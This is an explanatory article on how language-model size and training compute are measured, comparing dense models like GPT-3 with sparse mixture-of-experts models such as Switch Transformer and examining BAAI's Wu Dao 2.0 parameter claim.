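# The spread of frontier-scale language models among companies and governments, from GPT-3, Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 to 2026

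## What frontier-scale means and how model size is measured

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Developers usually announce a new model by its size, measured in parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, set the standard for size in May 2020 with GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of the same type.

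Other laboratories passed that figure within about a year. In January 2021, *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) presented a Google model with 1.6 trillion parameters. In June, the state-funded Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion. The press reported this as a new record, as in Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021).

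Switch Transformer and Wu Dao 2.0 each had roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but neither developer showed that its model was ten times as capable. Fedus and colleagues mainly compared Switch Transformer with T5, an earlier Google model. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021), written for the news site PingWest, describes wins for Wu Dao, but these were wins by sub-models over image systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E. *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*, published by Tsinghua University, where the project's leader works, gives the ratio of parameters but no test score against GPT-3. Knowing what a parameter count measures helps explain how a model can be ten times bigger without being ten times better.

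### Parameters, tokens and training

Before training, a model's parameters hold more or less arbitrary values. The model reads and produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word on average. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports 16.2 billion words of web text that became 22.9 billion tokens, a bit over 0.7 words each. During training, the developer runs text through the model in batches. At each token, the model computes probabilities for the next one, and an algorithm then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the right token. The loss never reaches zero, because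 text is never fully predictable.

People often confuse parameters with tokens. Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, for instance, describes Wu Dao as "trained on 1.75 trillion parameters". Developers train a model on tokens, and training sets the parameters' final values. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or over 200 billion words.

A dense model such as GPT-3 uses every parameter to process every token. A sparse model, or mixture of experts, sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts). A sparse model therefore has two sizes: its total parameters, all of which the developer has to store, and its active parameters, which it uses on any one token. Switch Transformer is sparse, and its 1.6 trillion parameters are a total. BAAI also built Wu Dao 2.0 on a mixture-of-experts framework. Totals can mislead even within one family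 of models. Fedus and colleagues trained a related model with 395 billion parameters that did about ten times as much arithmetic per token. It scored 89.6 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, against 87.7 for the 1.6-trillion-parameter version.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication. A rule of thumb gets close to the figure from two inputs:

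training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. A second pass, backwards through the network, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about four more. Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule. Brown and colleagues applied it to GPT-3, leaving out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it typically takes less than 10% of the total computation in models like these.

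For GPT-3 the sum is:

6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, because they start from a more exact 174.6 billion parameters. They also give the total as 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine that sustained that speed would have needed about ten years to train the model.

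The rule is only approximate. DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, trained a 280-billion-parameter model called Gopher on 300 billion tokens. The rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP for it, while DeepMind's own count is 5.76 × 10^23. An error of an eighth matters little when comparing models that differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Missing inputs are a bigger problem. Tsinghua University's account of Wu Dao 2.0 gives neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens, so nobody can use the rule to calculate its training compute.

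Models with very different parameter counts can also take about the same compute to train. Brown and colleagues used around 50 petaFLOP/s-days to train a small version of GPT-3 with about 2.7 billion parameters. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, took about as much because it was trained on far more text.

### Why parameters became the headline figure

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as a developer adds parameters, data or compute, so long as neither of the other two is holding the model back. For parameters the curve is:

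L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N_c is a constant that they fitted to the data. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, which is about 0.95, so it cuts the loss by 5%. By the same formula a tenfold increase cuts it by about 16%. So even a dense model with ample training text would not have been "ten times GPT-3" in anything except storage and arithmetic. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the parallel point about compute: large multiples of it can bring only modest drops in loss. It also warns that the slope differs between settings, which is a reason not to lean on the curve far outside the range where somebody has measured it.

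A small drop in loss can, however, come with a large change in usefulness. GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, and according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) it could do tasks from few or no examples, which GPT-2 mostly could not. Experts at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several of them expected the trend to hold for much larger models, which gave anyone who agreed a reason to watch the parameter count.

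Kaplan and colleagues also advised developers on how to divide additional compute between model size and training text, and this probably did more to focus attention on parameters than the curve did. They concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The laboratories followed this advice. The table below takes its sizes and token counts from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*; the last two columns are calculated from those figures, using the 6 × N × D rule for compute.

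| Dense model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute by the rule (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10^23 |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10^23 |
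| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 |

Without the last row, the models rank in the same order by parameter count as by compute. Parameter count was a decent stand-in for compute while everyone trained dense models on about 300 billion tokens. That changed in 2021 with Switch Transformer, which was sparse, and a year later with Chinchilla, which was trained on far more tokens.

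### What Chinchilla changed

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results in three ways, and each time found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. They attribute part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the schedule that shrinks the adjustments to a model's parameters over a training run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every run, so the loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been on a schedule that ended there. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that these measurements skewed the estimate towards bigger models.

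They then tested the prediction by spending Gopher's compute budget on Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size trained on more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Size is an even worse guide when comparing Chinchilla with MT-NLG, which had over seven times the parameters and, by the rule, about one and a half times the compute. Chinchilla still scored higher on three of the four common-sense tests with scores for both models, though on one of them by less than a point. Training compute can therefore misrank models too, if a developer splits it badly between parameters and text.

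The test was imperfect. DeepMind had only two comparable runs at that scale, and it also changed the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the mix of data slightly. Training on more text also makes it more likely that the text included some test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues put more weight on tests such as MMLU, where they thought this was less of a concern. Still, a gain on 51 of 57 subjects looks too broad for those differences to explain.

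"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) implies a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had fewer than two. The paper projects that a 175-billion-parameter model like GPT-3 should have at least 3.7 trillion tokens, over twelve times what OpenAI used. A dense model with a trillion parameters is unlikely to be the best choice for any training budget below 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-3's. Readers therefore learn little from the announcement of a trillion-parameter model unless the developer also gives the number of active parameters and training tokens.

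*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. Each token a finished model processes requires about two operations per active parameter, so a developer who expects many users may prefer to train a smaller model well past that ratio.

Parameter count and the 6 × N × D rule both describe pre-training, the long first phase on general text. Developers now also train models further on particular tasks, or with rewards for good answers, and let them generate long stretches of intermediate text before answering. Neither N nor the number of pre-training tokens reflects this extra work. Brown and colleagues' 2020 results show small versions of both effects. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 scored 34.5 after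 extra training on the task. GPT-3, with ten times the compute but no such training, scored 29.9. On a similar test, WebQuestions, GPT-3 scored 14.4 with a bare instruction and 41.5 with worked examples in the prompt. Its parameters and training were the same both times, but the examples gave it more text to process at the moment of use. Where a developer does not publish the compute for later training, a figure from the rule is best read as a minimum.

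### What it means to have a model

A company or ministry that claims to have a large model may have trained it, may hold its weights (the trained parameters), or may only have access to it through a provider.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a computing cluster that Microsoft provided, so a developer does not need to own the machines it uses. Training mostly gives the developer the know-how to train such a model again.

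An organisation that holds the weights can run the model, copy it and train it further, and no supplier can switch it off. At two bytes per parameter, weights of GPT-3's size take up about 350 gigabytes. They fit on an ordinary disk, but running the model takes several data-centre chips. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) identifies OPT-175B as the first downloadable model to reach 10^23 FLOP. Meta released it in May 2022, and whoever downloaded it had a model as large as GPT-3 without having to train one.

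A customer who only has access to a model sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights and can end the arrangement. Companies can build products this way, so a working product is weak evidence that the company behind it has trained a model. Rahman and colleagues found that the chat service YouChat and the writing service rytr had no model of their own and relied on OpenAI's. They could not determine whether Salesforce's EinsteinGPT ran on an OpenAI model or a custom one.

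### A fixed yardstick and a moving one

A GPT-3-class model is a language model trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, about a third of the compute used for GPT-3. Because this threshold is fixed, it is useful for measuring how far a known level of technology has spread. It also becomes cheaper to reach over time. Rahman and colleagues estimated that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at December 2023 cloud prices. By April 2024 they had confirmed 81 AI models above the threshold, 69 of them language models. A model above the threshold is not necessarily as good as GPT-3, because developers can waste compute.

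A frontier-scale model is one close to the largest of its time in training compute. GPT-3 was frontier-scale in 2020, but by April 2024, when Rahman and colleagues placed the frontier at 10^25 FLOP or more, its training compute was at least thirty times too small. They assumed that frontier training compute grows about fourfold a year, a pace at which a model falls a factor of ten behind in roughly twenty months. A count of frontier-scale models therefore needs a date and a stated cut-off for what counts as close. Lawmakers face the same difficulty when they write a compute threshold into a statute, because a fixed number covers more models every year.

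## Comparing dense and sparse models: Google's Switch Transformer

Switch Transformer is a good case for learning to compare sparse models with dense ones because Google published its design, test results and trained weights. Fedus and colleagues trained a family of models under that name to find out whether a model improves when it gains parameters but does no more arithmetic per token. The largest, Switch-C, has 1,571 billion parameters, which is the source of the 1.6 trillion figure in headlines.

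### How the routing works

Models like GPT-3 and Switch Transformer are stacks of layers, each of which applies attention and then a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the same feed-forward network in a given layer. Switch Transformer has many copies of that network, called experts, each with its own parameters. Most models in the Switch Transformer family have experts in every other layer, while Switch-C has them in every layer.

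A small extra component, the router, determines which expert processes which token. It multiplies the token's internal representation x, a list of numbers, by a set of trainable weights and so computes one score h_i for each expert. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i(x) = exp(h_i) / [exp(h_1) + exp(h_2) + … + exp(h_n)]

Here n is the number of experts. Suppose there are four, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 for some token. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The token goes to the first expert only, and the layer multiplies that expert's output by 0.64. The router could not learn without this multiplication. The choice of an expert is all or nothing, so the training algorithm cannot adjust it in small steps, but the factor of 0.64 varies smoothly with the router's weights.

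Earlier designs sent each token to two or more experts. In 2017, Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Switch Transformer paper, and other colleagues had conjectured that a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn. Fedus and colleagues found that one was enough. In tests with 128 experts on the same 32 processor cores, their best model using one expert per token reached a set level of quality in 62.8 hours, compared with 68.7 hours for the best model using two.

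The experts sit on different chips, and the software has to fix in advance how many tokens each can take:

expert capacity = (tokens per batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

If the router splits a batch of 16 tokens among four experts as 6, 5, 3 and 2, a capacity factor of 1 gives each expert room for four, so three tokens overflow. Dropped tokens skip the experts and pass unchanged to the next layer. A factor of 1.25 makes room for five per expert and leaves one token dropped. A factor of 1.5 fits every token, but the experts then have 24 places for 16 tokens, and the chips waste memory and arithmetic on the eight empty ones. In the actual models, usually less than 1% of tokens overflowed, and low factors of 1 to 1.25 worked best. Fedus and colleagues also tried sending the overflow to each token's second-choice expert, but this brought no benefit.

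Overflow stays low only if the router spreads the tokens evenly, so training adds a penalty for uneven loads:

load-balancing loss = α × n × (f_1 P_1 + f_2 P_2 + … + f_n P_n)

f_i is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, P_i is the average probability that the router computes for it over the batch, and α is a constant, which Fedus and colleagues set at 0.01. In the example the fractions are 0.375, 0.3125, 0.1875 and 0.125. If the average probabilities are 0.35, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, the products add up to 0.281 and the penalty is 0.01125. A perfectly even load would give 0.01. The training algorithm cannot work on f_i directly, since it is a count, but it can adjust P_i. The busier an expert, the more its P_i adds to the penalty, so training shifts probability away from it.

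The number of experts therefore barely affects the computation per token. A model with 2,048 experts stores far more parameters than one with four, but each token still passes through one expert per layer. The only extra computation is in the router, which has to score more experts.

### What the largest models achieved

Fedus and colleagues compared their two largest models with T5-XXL, the biggest dense model in Google's T5 family. They report quality as negative log perplexity, which is the loss with a minus sign. The table gives the loss itself, so lower is better. These losses are not comparable with GPT-3's, because the models learned by filling in blanked-out stretches of web text, whereas GPT-3 learned to predict the next token.

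| Model | Parameters | Experts per expert layer | FLOP per sequence (forward pass) | Loss after 250,000 steps | Loss after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | none (dense) | 6.3 trillion | 1.147 | 1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 64 | 6.3 trillion | 1.086 | 1.008 |
| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 2,048 | 890 billion | 1.096 | 1.043 |

Switch-C stores about 143 times as many parameters as T5-XXL but does about a seventh of the computation on each sequence. It learned faster per step (one batch of text), and its loss after 250,000 steps was about the same as T5-XXL's after 500,000. The real gap may be wider, because T5-XXL's training text contained duplicated passages, which are easier to predict. Fedus and colleagues write that both sparse models were ahead by over 0.061 at 250,000 steps, but in their own table Switch-C's lead was only 0.051.

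Each of the speed-ups that made the paper well known compares how long two particular models took to reach the same loss in pre-training. The sevenfold speed-up is that of Switch-Base, a small sparse model with 64 experts, over T5-Base, which has 223 million parameters. Both did the same computation per token on the same 32 cores. T5-Base needed 450,000 steps to reach a loss that Switch-Base reached in 60,000. Switch-Base was also 2.5 times as fast as T5-Large, which does 3.5 times as much computation per token.

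The fourfold speed-up compares Switch-C with T5-XXL on the same compute budget. By the table's figures, Switch-C needed a fourteenth of the computation, because it took half as many steps and each step used a seventh as much. The speed-up is smaller than that, probably in part because the chips have to pass tokens back and forth between experts, which a FLOP count leaves out. None of these ratios involves GPT-3 or measures how well a finished model performs a task.

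### Setting Switch-C beside GPT-3

The paper does not list Switch-C's active parameters, which are needed for a comparison with GPT-3, but they can be estimated from T5-XXL. If T5-XXL uses all 11 billion of its parameters on each token, and the two models' sequences are equally long, then Switch-C uses 11 × 890/6,300, or about 1.6 billion. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives Switch Transformer 1,500 billion parameters and puts the active share at 0.10%, or 1.5 billion. GPT-3 uses all 175 billion of its parameters, so it does over 100 times as much arithmetic per token as Switch-C. The 1.6 billion estimate is probably high, and the gap may therefore be wider, because T5 and Switch-C both have one stack of layers that reads the input and another that writes the output, and a token passes through only one of them.

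Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, also published totals for the computation used in training. For Google's models, they multiplied the number of chips by the training time and the measured speed per chip. Switch Transformer trained for 27 days on 1,024 chips, each running at 34.4 trillion operations a second, which gives 8.22 × 10^22 FLOP. For GPT-3, they used OpenAI's total.

| Model | Parameters | Share active per token | Training compute (FLOP) |
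|---|---|---|---|
| GShard-600B (sparse) | 619 billion | 0.25% | 1.33 × 10^22 |
| T5 (dense) | 11 billion | 100% | 4.05 × 10^22 |
| Switch Transformer (sparse) | 1,500 billion | 0.10% | 8.22 × 10^22 |
| Meena (dense) | 2.6 billion | 100% | 1.12 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 (dense) | 175 billion | 100% | 3.14 × 10^23 |

GPT-3 has about a ninth as many parameters as Switch Transformer, but training it took nearly four times as much compute. By this count, Switch Transformer, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of the 10^23 FLOP that define a GPT-3-class model, while Meena, a Google chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, exceeds that threshold.

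If Switch-C trained on a trillion tokens, roughly as many as T5-XXL, the 6 × N × D rule gives 6 × (1.55 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP, about a ninth of the measured total. Fedus and colleagues do not state the actual token count. For T5, the rule is off by less than a factor of two. Patterson and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy. Their method counts every operation the chips executed, presumably including those on padding in half-empty experts, but padding seems unlikely to account for a factor of nine. Until someone explains the gap, it is safest to treat the rule's result for a sparse model as a lower bound. Both figures put Switch-C below the GPT-3-class line.

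GShard-600B, the sparse model with the least compute in the table, is a system for translating 100 languages into English. Google trained it in April 2020, the month before OpenAI published GPT-3. It had three and a half times as many parameters as GPT-3, which is why Patterson and colleagues compare GPT-3 only with "non-sparse" language models when they call it ten times larger. On BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, GShard scored an average of 13.5 points higher than separate models for each language. It also scored 7.4 points higher than a dense model with 2.3 billion parameters, although Google used about ten times as much compute to train the dense model.

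GLaM, a sparse Google model from late 2021, is closer to GPT-3 in purpose. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites it as having outperformed GPT-3 while using less computation and energy. This direct comparison establishes that sparse models can match GPT-3, which Switch-C's parameter count could not have done. FastMoE, the software underlying Wu Dao 2.0, routes tokens to experts in the same general way.

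### What the extra parameters are good for

Kaplan and colleagues had shown that loss falls as models grow, but in their dense models, parameters and computation increased together. Fedus and colleagues proposed that parameter count matters independently of the amount of computation, and they tested this by adding experts to T5-Base while leaving the computation per token unchanged.

| Parameters | 0.22 billion | 1.1 billion | 2.0 billion | 3.8 billion | 7.4 billion | 14.7 billion |
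|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.636 | 1.505 | 1.474 | 1.444 | 1.432 | 1.427 |

The loss falls at every step, which supports Fedus and colleagues' case, but the reductions shrink, from 0.131 for the first fivefold increase in parameters to 0.005 for the last doubling. Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, gave further evidence that the gain depends on the parameters themselves. When the researchers distilled the 14.7-billion-parameter model into a dense model the size of T5-Base, the smaller model kept only 28% of the improvement.

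The benefit was uneven across tasks. Fedus and colleagues tested Switch-XXL after it had trained on about half as much text as T5-XXL. On TriviaQA, where models answer factual questions from memory, Switch-XXL scored 47.5 and T5-XXL scored 42.9, both without an additional round of pre-training called salient span masking. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tests that lean more on reasoning, Switch-XXL scored 87.5 and T5 scored 89.3. Across their models, they noticed that at the same loss, large dense models often did better on SuperGLUE and sparse ones on TriviaQA, but they cautioned that they had too few models to be sure.

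The same split probably explains why Switch-C scored about two points lower on SQuAD than Switch-XXL, which has a quarter of the parameters. SQuAD asks questions about a passage that contains the answers, so a large store of facts helps less than careful processing of the passage. Fedus and colleagues wrote that Switch-XXL does about ten times as much computation per token as Switch-C, though their table gives seven times as much per sequence. They called the SQuAD result a striking anomaly and said that nobody understood well how a fine-tuned model's quality depends on parameters and computation.

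However, Switch-XXL also had the lower pre-training loss, 1.008 against 1.043 after 500,000 steps, so it may have been the better model overall. Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, avoided this problem by comparing models with equal loss but different degrees of sparsity. These models scored about the same on language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, with no sign of the advantage on factual knowledge that Fedus and colleagues thought they saw. In reading comprehension, including SQuAD, the denser models did better. Abnar and colleagues suspect this is because a sparse model does less computation per token when in use. Consistent with this, sparse models gained more than dense ones when they could write out intermediate steps before answering. The experiments were small, though, and the researchers say the explanation needs more work.

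### Converting a sparse model into a dense equivalent

People who compare models would like a single number for each: the size of the dense model that performs as well as the sparse one. A popular rule of thumb takes the geometric mean of total and active parameters:

dense equivalent ≈ √(total × active)

For Switch-C this gives √(1,571 × 1.55), or about 49 billion. That is at least more sensible than 1,571 billion.

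The Switch Transformer results allow a rough test of the rule. After 500,000 steps, T5-Large, with 0.74 billion parameters, had a loss of 1.350, and T5-XXL, with 11 billion, had a loss of 1.095. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.078, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. The same power law gives the size of the dense T5 model that would have had the same loss as each sparse model. The last three columns are calculations from the figures of Fedus and colleagues.

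| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Geometric mean | Dense size with equal loss, 250,000 steps | Dense size with equal loss, 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch-Base | 7.4 billion | 0.22 billion | 1.3 billion | 1.0 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Switch-Large | 26 billion | 0.74 billion | 4.4 billion | 3.5 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 11 billion | 66 billion | 23 billion | 32 billion |
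| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 1.6 billion | 49 billion | 20 billion | 21 billion |

The rule does surprisingly well for the two smaller models but overrates the two largest by a factor of two or more. This test is crude because the line is based on only two points, the largest estimates lie beyond those points, and T5-XXL's easier training text pushes those estimates down. But the errors would have to be large for the rule to hold for Switch-C, and they give no reason to treat Switch-C as equivalent to a dense model of GPT-3's size.

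For very small models, the geometric-mean rule errs in the opposite direction, underestimating the sparse model. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) reports a loss of 1.579 for a sparse model, compared with 1.655 for a dense model with the same number of active parameters and 1.561 for a dense model with the same total number. The rule would place the sparse model about halfway between the two dense models, but its loss was about four-fifths of the way to the lower figure.

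Research on scaling laws has made it fairly clear why no fixed conversion between sparse and dense parameter counts can work. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) trained models of six sizes with up to 512 experts. They defined an effective parameter count, a dense equivalent calculated from measured losses, and found that adding experts helped less as the underlying model grew. Because they trained every model on 130 billion tokens, they could not test what happens with more text.

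Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, let the amount of text vary as well, in over 280 training runs. Their law has this form:

L = A(n) / N^p(n) + B(n) / D^q(n) + c

N is the number of active parameters, D the number of training tokens, n the number of experts and c the loss that no model can avoid. A dense model has n = 1. A, B, p and q change with the number of experts. Setting the sparse model's loss equal to a dense model's and solving for the dense size gives the dense equivalent. D remains in the answer, so the equivalent depends on how long the developer trained the model. Ludziejewski and colleagues build on earlier evidence that experts improve a model of a given size more when training is longer. The table above shows the same pattern, with Switch-XXL's equivalent rising from 23 to 32 billion parameters between 250,000 and 500,000 steps.

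A sparse model can beat a dense one with the same total number of parameters, although the geometric mean implies that it can't. It does less work per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute. Ludziejewski and colleagues trained models with 1.1 billion total parameters on equal compute, and those with two or four experts reached a lower loss than the dense one. Their rule of thumb is that a model with E experts, where E is at most eight, outperforms a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on E times as many tokens.

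The benefits of sparsity also drop sharply beyond 256 experts, according to a 2022 finding cited in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026). Switch-C has 2,048 in each layer, which may be why it falls so far short of its geometric mean. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that features such as the share of experts that every token uses interact in their effect on the loss, and that increasing one of them does not always move the loss in the same direction. In *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian, Chen and colleagues describe predicting a sparse model's capacity from its configuration as an unresolved problem, which they trained over 300 models to study.

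There is some theoretical reason to favour the active parameter count. In the analysis in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the rate at which loss falls with size depends on the active parameters, and extra experts mainly shift the curve by a constant. But Ludziejewski and colleagues found in experiments that the exponents change with the number of experts, which does not fit neatly with this analysis, so the question remains open.

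How model size is measured has mattered more since 2021, because developers have been adding total parameters faster than active ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points to Alibaba's Qwen models, which went from 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters to 397 billion total and 17 billion active in one generation. The newer model is 69% larger by total parameters, 23% smaller by active parameters, and 14% larger by the geometric mean of the two.

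These conversions all concern loss. On the cost of running a model, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, finds that a sparse model is cheaper to serve than a dense one with the same total parameters, but more expensive than a dense one with the same active parameters. The inactive parameters still add to the cost because the chips have to hold every expert's weights in memory and keep moving them into place for the calculation, as *Can Mixture-of-Experts Surpass Dense LLMs* (2025) explains.

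### What to ask a developer

A comparison between a sparse model and a dense one should include each model's total parameters, active parameters and training tokens. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) describes a consensus that total parameters, active parameters or both affect a sparse model's performance more than anything else in its design. The number of tokens is also necessary because neither parameter count shows how much training a model had. 6 × active parameters × tokens gives a lower bound on training compute, and total parameters give the memory that the model needs.

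If the developer doesn't report the number of active parameters, readers tend to put the total into the formula instead. For Switch-C and a trillion tokens, that gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 30 times GPT-3's training compute and about 115 times what Patterson and colleagues measured. A model below the GPT-3-class line would then appear far above it. If the developer says only that the model is a mixture of experts, without giving the share of parameters or number of experts used per token, a guess at the active parameters could be far off. The share is 0.10% for Switch Transformer and over 9% for the older Qwen model, more than 90 times as much.

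Leaving out a sparse model's total parameter count makes it look easier to run than it is. At two bytes per parameter, Switch-C's weights take up about 3.1 terabytes, nine times as much as GPT-3's, whereas a model with only its 1.6 billion active parameters would fit on a laptop. Anyone can check the total, because Google has put the weights of all the Switch models online.

Missing token counts are harder to spot, because a model looks fully described without them. The number of parameters stays the same throughout training, so it doesn't show how long a model was trained. When Fedus and colleagues tested Switch-XXL on SuperGLUE, it had been trained on 503 billion tokens, about half as many as T5-XXL. A reader who knew only the parameter counts would have blamed the design for any effect of the shorter training. When a developer does not publish the token count, readers can instead calculate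 the total compute from the number of chips, the days of training and the speed the chips sustained, as was done for Switch-C. Using the peak speed in the chips' specifications would overstate it, since Google's chips could reach 123 trillion operations a second but averaged 34.4 trillion during Switch Transformer's training.

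## Checking a claimed model: Wu Dao 2.0

Anyone can check the size of Switch Transformer against a paper and a set of weights. The size of Wu Dao 2.0 is harder to check because the figure of 1.75 trillion parameters comes from a launch event. BAAI, which the Beijing government helps to fund, held the event on 1 June 2021, less than three months after launching Wu Dao 1.0. Wu Dao 1.0 consisted of four separate projects: Wen Hui (language and reasoning), Wen Lan (images and text), Wen Yuan (Chinese text) and Wen Su (protein structures). *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveys 26 large Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. The largest Wu Dao 1.0 model it lists has 11.3 billion parameters, so BAAI's figure for Wu Dao 2.0 was about 155 times as large.

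### What BAAI announced

According to the technology news site VentureBeat, BAAI said it had trained Wu Dao 2.0 on 4.9 terabytes of text and images in Chinese and English. It used both supercomputers and ordinary GPUs, the graphics chips most developers use to train models. At the conference, BAAI's developers compared their work with GPT-3 and with image models from OpenAI and Google. They claimed records on nine international benchmarks, including tests of image labelling, image generation and learning from a few examples.

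Du lists Didi, Xiaomi, Meituan, Baidu, ByteDance and JD.com among the companies working with BAAI. Alibaba's research lab was helping to turn CogView, the project's image generator, into a tool for designing made-to-order clothes. For 2022, BAAI planned a platform through which other companies' software could use its models, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. These partnerships are evidence that somebody found part of the project useful, but they provide little evidence about a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, since CogView has only 4 billion.

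Most reporters led with the parameter count. Global Times called Wu Dao both gigantic and smart. Forbes promised "bigger, stronger, faster AI from China" in a headline that Ding and Xiao cite. VentureBeat said that Wu Dao 2.0 could write text indistinguishable from a human's, and concluded that the United States had work to do to close the gap. The article's only comparison between Wu Dao 2.0 and GPT-3 is the ratio of their parameter counts. It also quotes Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, who used the phrase "model diffusion" to describe several states and companies building models in the style of GPT-3, an observation that remains accurate.

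### Five questions to ask about a claimed model

Ding and Xiao, writing almost two years after the launch, found no paper that clearly describes the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't exist, because developers also withhold details for commercial reasons, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to check the claimed parameter count against. By contrast, Google's paper on Switch Transformer gives the number of experts, the computation per sequence and the test scores of each model.

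BAAI's announcement, as the press and Tsinghua reported it, gives neither the number of active parameters nor the number of training tokens. The token count can't be worked out from the 4.9 terabytes of data, because the collection mixes pictures with text, and a developer may train a model on part of a collection once or on all of it several times. Google's paper also omits both figures for Switch-C, but outsiders can estimate them from its other data.

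A claimed model is easier to check if outsiders can download its weights or use it through an interface. BAAI did build its Wu Dao platform. When Ding and Xiao applied for access to Chinese models in January 2023, it was one of only four offerings open to the public, and it didn't screen its users. But they don't report which models it served, so the platform's existence is weak evidence for the largest one. Google put Switch Transformer's weights online, so outsiders can download that model.

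The nine records are BAAI's own claims, and Ding and Xiao cite no independent test of the 1.75-trillion-parameter model. They also warn that some of the scores may not be comparable with GPT-3's, because the two laboratories may have worded their prompts differently. Google also ran the published tests of Switch Transformer itself, but anyone with enough computer memory can repeat them.

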